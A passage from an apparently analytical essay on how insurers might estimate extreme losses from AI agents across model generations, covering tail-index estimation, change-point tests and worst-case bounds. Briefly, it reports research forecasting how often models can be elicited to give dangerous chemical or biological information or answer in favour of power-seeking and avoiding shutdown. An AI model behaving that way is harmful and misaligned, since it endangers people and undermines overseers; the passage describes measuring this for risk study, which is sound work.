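Stability over time is harder to defend. The model predicts about one event ten times the size of MOVEit in 28 years. If MOVEit is valued at $1 billion, as the researchers do in this check, the historical list contains nine such events from 1998 to 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of all the losses on the list fell between 1998 and 2004, and that their model fits the later years better. That is true, but it also means the process probably changed around 2004. The change was for the better, so an insurer who had extrapolated from the earlier years would have charged too much.

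The average intervals in the table also understate the risk. If half of the resamples imply a $200 billion event every 20 years and the other half every 400 years, the average interval is 210 years, but the average chance per year is 2.6%, or about once in 38 years. Insurers' expected payouts depend on the chance per year. The intervals in the real resamples have a standard deviation three times their average, so the difference matters a great deal.

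The conversion from victims to dollars is also unreliable. Henderson and colleagues use a list that puts the cost of the faulty 2024 CrowdStrike update at $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions for the United States alone. A tenfold error in the starting value makes the extrapolated loss wrong by the same factor.

The estimate is still a sensible baseline for ordinary cyber insurance. Its exponent is close to the 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette found for stolen identities, but the two studies measure different things, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The estimate is a much weaker baseline for losses from AI because the claims end in 2024, before any model had completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack. The return period of 206 years is what we would expect if the conditions of 2020 to 2024 lasted for centuries.

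## Estimating extreme losses across model generations

An insurer with claims from several model generations must decide how much weight to give the older ones. Pooling all the claims assumes that the tail of the loss distribution has not changed. Using only the latest generation avoids that assumption but leaves far fewer large losses for estimating the tail. Pooling would have worked for data breaches, whose sizes kept the same distribution for years, but not for nuclear accidents, whose distribution changed.

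### Pooling or starting again

The fewer exceedances an insurer has, the less it knows about ξ. *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* (2004) proves that the error in the usual estimate approaches a normal distribution as the data grow. With k exceedances, its standard error is about

(1 + ξ)/√k

This gives 0.14 for McNeil's 109 Danish fires above 10 million kroner and 0.28 for the 36 above 20 million. Both match the values he reported.

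With 50 losses above the threshold and a true ξ of 0.5, the standard error is 0.21, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. That range is too wide to price an excess layer. If 5% of losses are above the threshold, the 1-in-10,000 loss exceeds it by about 9σ when ξ is 0.1 and by about 297σ when ξ is 0.9, where σ is the scale of the fitted curve.

Suppose the insurer also has 500 exceedances from earlier generations, for which ξ was 0.5. The next table gives the typical error (root mean square) in its estimate for the new generation. The calculation approximates the pooled estimate as an average weighted by the number of exceedances.

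| True ξ in the new generation | Pool all 550 exceedances | Use only the latest 50 | Average the old and new estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Pooling gives much better estimates if nothing has changed, but much worse ones after a large change. When the true value is 0.8, the two methods are about equally inaccurate. However, pooling gives an estimate near 0.53 with an interval of about 0.40 to 0.66, so the insurer would be confident in an estimate that is too low and would charge too little. Using only the fifty exceedances at least gives an interval wide enough to show how uncertain the estimate is.

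The last column is a simple version of a Bayesian analysis. The insurer treats the old estimate as a starting belief and decides in advance how far ξ might move between generations. If it expects a typical move of 0.2, it gives the old and new estimates about equal weight. According to *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026), Coles and Powell showed in 1996 that Bayesian methods represent the uncertainty about extreme quantiles more faithfully than standard ones. But the result depends on the assumed 0.2, which two or three generations of claims can't confirm.

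An insurer can also pool only ξ and estimate the scale separately for each group. *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* (2019) does this for operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems. It uses a common ξ of 0.61 because the 99% interval of every separate estimate contains that value, though one of the 95% intervals narrowly misses it. This check is reasonable, but intervals as wide as 0.1 to 0.9 would contain almost any common value.

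### How many large losses it takes to see a change

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from ξ₁ to ξ₂ in a two-sided test at the 5% level, an insurer needs about this many exceedances from each generation:

k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ((1 + ξ₁)² + (1 + ξ₂)²)/(ξ₂ − ξ₁)²

For a rise from 0.5 to 0.8, that is 7.84 × (2.25 + 3.24)/0.09, or about 480 from each generation. With only 50 from each, the chance of detecting the rise is about 15%.

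*High dimensional inference for extreme value indices* (2024) develops tests of whether ξ is equal across many groups and applies them to wind gusts at 35 Dutch weather stations, with 911 days of data each. An insurer could run a similar test before pooling losses from different model generations. But with 50 exceedances per generation, the insurer would usually find no significant difference even if the tail had become much heavier.

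If 5% of claims are exceedances, it takes 9,600 claims to get 480 exceedances. The second generation in the invented claims table fails 40 times per million tasks, so it would have to complete 240 million tasks to produce that many claims. A very large insurer might cover that many tasks, or a group of insurers that shared their records, as Trout and colleagues recommend. But the data could still arrive too late, because claims data can lag by a year or more, and AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra about three months after GPT-6 Astra came out. By the time an insurer has a full record of one generation, its customers may be using models two or three generations newer.

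*Hill's estimator*, the average of ln(loss/threshold) over the exceedances, needs less data. Its standard error is ξ/√k instead of (1 + ξ)/√k, so detecting the same rise would take only about 78 exceedances per generation. The standard error is smaller because the estimator assumes that the tail above the threshold is exactly Pareto, and the estimate is biased if it isn't.

Neither sample size helps if the exceedances come from a part of the tail where ordinary failures outnumber new ones. In the mixture from the section on fitting, new failures are the majority only above $460,000. Collecting 480 losses above that size would take about 24 million claims.

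### Tests for a change in the tail

An insurer can also look for a change in ξ without knowing when it happened. A *change-point test* typically compares an estimate of ξ from the first part of a record with one from the whole record, and repeats this for every possible dividing point. *Change-point tests for the tail parameter of Long Memory Stochastic Volatility* (2020) describes this procedure.

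Kim and Lee (2009), in *Test for tail index change in stationary time series*, also studied a simpler version that only counts exceedances. If nothing changes, the first half of a record should contain about half of them. With n losses and k exceedances, the test statistic is

T = (1/√k) × the largest gap, over all l, between the exceedances among the first l losses and the expected number, kl/n

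For independent losses, a value of T above 1.35 indicates a change at the 5% level. Suppose 50 of 1,000 losses are exceedances and only 10 of those fall in the first half, where 25 would be expected without a change. The gap is 15, so T is at least 2.1 and the insurer would conclude that something had changed.

In simulations with 1,000 observations and 50 exceedances, Kim and Lee raised ξ from 0.33 to 1. The test detected the change 71% of the time when it came after 250 observations, 99% when it came after 500, and 95% when it came after 750. With ten exceedances and a change after 250 observations, the detection rate fell to 6%, about the same as the test's false-alarm rate.

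These results are good, but they come from an easy case. The new distribution replaced the old one completely and supplied at least 250 of the observations. In the mixture, only one failure in 1,000 is new, so the share of losses above the old 95th percentile rises from 5% to 5.03%, a change too small to detect by counting. Kim and Lee also tried a version that uses the sizes of the exceedances, but it performed worse.

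*Change-Point Testing for Risk Measures in Time Series* (2018) tests for a change in the average loss beyond the 95th percentile instead of a change in ξ. Its test is also more likely to detect a change when the sample is larger. Any such test can detect a change only after the new process has produced large losses, which an insurer that sells an excess layer has to pay.

With enough data, researchers have detected changes in tails. *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis* (2019) rejects a constant ξ for one type of operational loss at the bank UniCredit, with a p-value close to zero. Large losses became more severe from 2008 to 2011, during the financial and euro crises.

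Even in a long record, a change in the scale of losses can look like a change in shape. In *Time-Varying Tails*, Li and Peng (2026) simulated 9,000 losses with a constant shape parameter ξ of 0.25 and doubled the losses' size for a tenth of the period. One type of estimator wrongly showed ξ falling to 0.15. The same error could occur if firms doubled their agents' spending limits.

Li and Peng designed an estimator that largely avoids this problem and applied it to 9,179 days of returns on the S&P 500 share index. A simple moving estimate of ξ, based on the 50 largest losses in each 500-day window, ranged from 0.24 to 0.78. Their estimate ranged only from 0.22 to 0.42, and a test did not reject a constant ξ (p = 0.22). After they filtered out changes in volatility, the test did reject a constant ξ (p ≤ 0.02). The conclusion from these 36 years of daily data therefore depends on whether the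 test uses raw or filtered losses.

The risk estimates changed mostly because the general level of large losses changed, with ξ mattering less. This suggests that an insurer should update its threshold and scale promptly even if it can't yet estimate a new ξ. During the crisis of 2008 and 2009, losses exceeded a fixed estimate on 10.7% of days, although the estimate was meant to be exceeded on only 1%. Updating the threshold and ξ over time cut this to 4.8%, still nearly five times the intended rate.

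### Letting the tail depend on ability, access and usage

Another approach uses all the claims but lets the tail depend on measured characteristics, which statisticians call *covariates*. Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Hofert (2016), in *An extreme value approach for modeling Operational Risk losses depending on covariates*, let the frequency λ of large losses, the shape ξ and the scale σ each vary with a category x and with time t:

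ln λ = f₁(x) + h₁(t)

ξ = f₂(x) + h₂(t)

ln((1 + ξ)σ) = f₃(x) + h₃(t)

Each f assigns a constant to each category, and each h is a smooth curve over time. The third equation uses (1 + ξ)σ instead of σ because this makes errors in estimating shape and scale nearly independent. The fitting procedure penalises sharp bends, so the curves don't follow every fluctuation in the data.

They applied the model to 950 publicly reported operational losses since 1980, from ten business lines. An earlier presentation by Hofert, Chavez-Demoulin and Embrechts (2014) gives the details. The threshold was the median loss, about £11 million, because the sample was too small for a higher one. In the model they selected, frequency and scale depended on both business line and time, but ξ depended only on business line. In 80% of cases, the estimates of ξ suggested an infinite mean.

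So more than three decades of data supported differences in ξ between kinds of business but not a trend in ξ over time. Some categories had few losses, including one business line with only 12, and the records did not include company size. Hofert and colleagues thought the rising number of losses probably reflected better reporting.

For AI agents, the natural covariates are ability, access and usage. Usage should mainly affect how often failures occur. Access, meaning what an agent may spend, read or change, should affect the size of losses. Evidence from other industries supports this. Embrechts, Mizgier and Chen, in *Modeling operational risk depending on covariates*, found that firms with more weaknesses in their internal controls had more severe losses. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) similarly fits a GPD to cyber losses, with parameters that depend on the company and the event.

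The effect of an agent's access on losses is much easier to study than the effect of its model's ability. Within one generation, firms use models of similar ability, but some let an agent refund $500 and others let it pay $20,000 invoices, so an insurer can compare these firms directly. Two generations of claims provide only two values of ability, and its effect is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed between the generations.

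Suppose ξ was 0.4 for a generation that could complete one-hour tasks and 0.5 for one that could complete four-hour tasks. If each fourfold increase in task length adds another 0.1, ξ will be 0.6 for a generation that can complete 16-hour tasks. But with 50 exceedances per generation, the standard error of that forecast is 0.47, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.5. The calculation also assumes a straight-line relationship, and two points are too few to test that.

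Smooth curves over time also fit a jump poorly, because the penalty on sharp bends spreads the jump over the surrounding years. The insurer could instead give each generation its own constant, but for the newest generation that amounts to a separate fit on very little data.

### Worst-case bounds

Lam and Mottet assume only that the probability density is *convex* beyond some loss size a, meaning that it falls more and more gently as losses get larger, as all the common loss curves do. They then look for the convex tail that gives the worst answer to the insurer's question, rather than fitting a tail.

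The method needs three numbers from the better-known part of the distribution: the density η at a, the slope −ν of the density there, and the chance β of a loss above a. For the chance of a loss far above a, the worst case works out as

β − η²/(2ν)

The density can't fall more steeply than its initial slope, so at least η²/(2ν) of the probability has to lie just above a. The rest could lie arbitrarily far out.

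The ordinary failures in the mixture have a Pareto tail with exponent 3. If a is $100,000, β is 0.1%, and the worst-case chance of a loss above $10 million is 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600. The true chance is 1 in 1 billion before the new failures appear and about 1 in 4 million afterwards. The bound holds in both cases, but it is too cautious to use as a price. For cover that pays the part of each loss between $10 million and $20 million, it implies a price of $6.25 million per 1,000 failures, while the expected payment is about $1,600 even with the new failures.

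Lam and Mottet acknowledge that their bounds can be too pessimistic and recommend them mainly for small samples. This example has no finite bound if the cover has no upper limit.

A new cluster of large losses can break even this weak assumption. In the claims table at the start, one failure in 100 is a new kind that costs $5 million. The density falls after the ordinary losses and rises again near $5 million, which a convex density can't do. A bound from old claims also assumes that the share of losses above the threshold a hasn't changed. If the insurer had calculated its worst case from the ordinary failures above, it would have put the chance of a $5 million loss at no more than 0.0625%. The real chance would be at least 1%, 16 times as high.

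### Using test results before there are claims

Testers can examine a new model on or before its release day, so insurers can get test results without the delay that comes with claims. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers treat an agent's performance scores, specifications and safeguards as "quasi-actuarial" data. They compare this to cyber insurance, where specialists test a customer's defences by trying to break in. They also suggest that insurers work with model providers to track how much each policyholder uses its agents.

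Tests mainly help an insurer estimate how often an agent will fail. To price a policy, the insurer can multiply that failure rate by a severity estimated from the agent's access and from similar losses that didn't involve AI. This should work well for common failures if the tests resemble real use.

Rare failures are harder to test for. The new kind of failure in the claims table occurs once in five million tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a failure is rarer than that, a tester would need about 15 million runs without seeing it.

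In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a method that needs fewer test queries. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's response to it shows a given behaviour. This is more informative than recording only success or failure, because a query that fails to produce dangerous instructions in one attempt may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing them.

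The forecast then works as follows:

1. Take a sample of m queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

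The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also supplies the GPD. This approach, called the Gumbel-tail method, assumes that the highest scores behave like the largest values from a Gumbel distribution, for which this relationship is close to linear far out in the tail.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. The tenfold increase in queries lowers −ln p from 9.2 to 6.9, which multiplies it by 0.75. If the next two tenfold increases each multiply it by 0.75 again, −ln p falls to 3.9, and the worst query in 100,000 would elicit the behavior about 2% of the time.

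Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries generated for each. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, plus the base model of each, and usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings.

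The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which gives false reassurance. A simpler method, which assumed a log-normal distribution for −ln p, did so 72% of the time.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the log-normal method. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three on average. The absolute errors were small because the probabilities were mostly tiny. But when an insurer multiplies a small probability by a large loss, an error of a factor of 50 in the probability makes the expected loss wrong by the same factor.

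Other forecasts were more accurate. One predicted the share of queries whose chance of eliciting a key word exceeded a set level, when few or none of the test queries had exceeded it. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal method. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 different background instructions and answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not reflect how a model behaves in more open-ended situations.

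The method extrapolates from a small number of queries to a much larger one, for one model and one behaviour that the tester has already chosen. It does not predict how the next generation will behave or estimate the size of a loss. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, though they note that attackers may adapt and users may put models to new uses. Both are more likely when a new generation has new abilities.

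An insurer could instead repeat the test for each generation. Extrapolating from 5,000 test tasks to five million is a thousandfold increase, about the largest that Jones and colleagues tried. But for agents, measuring an elicitation probability usually takes many full runs of a task, which is practical for refund tasks but not for simulated cyber-attacks.

### Pricing failures that nobody has seen

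Testers need to know what to look for, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses failures that have not happened and that nobody has yet described. It divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose moving as many as possible out of the last group. One team writes detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams then repeat the process.

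Terrorism insurance offers a precedent for estimating losses from a kind of event that has never happened. For 2024, the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the amount of material and the wind direction, so an insurer can look up which of its policies cover buildings and workers in the affected area.

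Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Suppose underwriters judge that, in any given year, a faulty update to a shared model has a 1 in 50 chance of costing an insurer $20 million, and agents spreading malicious software have a 1 in 500 chance of costing it $400 million. The expected losses are $400,000 and $800,000 a year, so the rarer scenario contributes more. But if its true probability is 1 in 5,000, its expected loss is only $80,000 a year.

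The cost estimate is probably more reliable than the probability, because the cost depends on contracts and exposures that the insurer can check, while the probability is a judgement. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to be independent of the scenario writers, and argue that detailed scenarios can restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency. But detail can also mislead, because people often find a vivid, specific story more believable even though each added detail makes it less probable.

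Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under their assumptions, the process gives better estimates than observed events alone. They have not shown that real teams achieve this, and they accept that the process can't remove uncertainty about events no one has imagined.

### Limits and exclusions

An insurer can also make its price depend less on the tail by covering only a lower part of each loss, such as the part between $100,000 and $200,000. In the mixture, the new failures raise the expected payment for this cover by about 11%, compared with the 435-fold rise for cover between $10 million and $20 million. An insurer that prices the lower cover from its pooled old claims would therefore lose relatively little if it were wrong about the new generation.

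The drawback is that customers keep the losses they can least afford. An insurer whose customers share a model must also either cap what it pays for their combined losses or exclude failures of that model. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures at the model provider for now, because insurers can't yet insure them, but warn more generally that exclusions leave businesses without cover.

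Separate arrangements have been proposed for the most extreme risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over AI systems. These include a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, special liability rules and government backing. They spread or transfer the loss, but somebody still has to decide how much money to set aside.

### Matching the method to the cause of the jump

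Whatever explains the jumps in ability, an insurer has good reason to pool claims for ordinary failures, adjusting for access and usage, and to model new failures as a separate component of the mixture. It can estimate the tail of ordinary losses from the pooled claims. Tests can help it estimate w, the share of new failures, and scenarios and spending limits can help it estimate the size of the new losses. The explanations for the jumps differ mainly in when the insurer can learn w.

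If the jumps are metric artifacts, earlier models already had the ability behind the new failures but showed it very rarely. The insurer can look for it with finer measures, such as success on single steps or with hints, and extend the trend to the next model. A loss model with ability as a covariate makes sense in this case, provided that ability is measured with tests and not inferred from insurance claims.

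If an ability is absent below some threshold, a trend fitted to earlier models cannot be used to predict when it will appear. The insurer has to test the new model directly, and rely on scenarios and low coverage limits until it has the results. In this case, it is more useful to have a contract that lets the insurer change the price or the limit when the customer changes models.

Randomness between training runs adds uncertainty that more claims from old generations can't remove. If some abilities depend on chance in training, as in the experiments where runs split into clusters, all the claims from one generation reflect a single random outcome. The sample size for estimating how much generations differ is therefore the number of generations, which may be two or three, even if there are a million claims.

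Suppose the next model has a 30% chance of acquiring the ability behind the new failures in the mixture. The expected payment above $10 million is $5 per 1,000 failures if it doesn't and about $12,600 if it does. Before the model is trained, the average over the two outcomes is about $3,800. An insurer that charges this average can expect either to collect far too much or to pay out more than three times what it charged. Selling more policies doesn't spread this risk if all the customers use the same model. Testing the released model can reveal whether it has the ability, but the insurer can use the result only if it hasn't already fixed its prices for the year.
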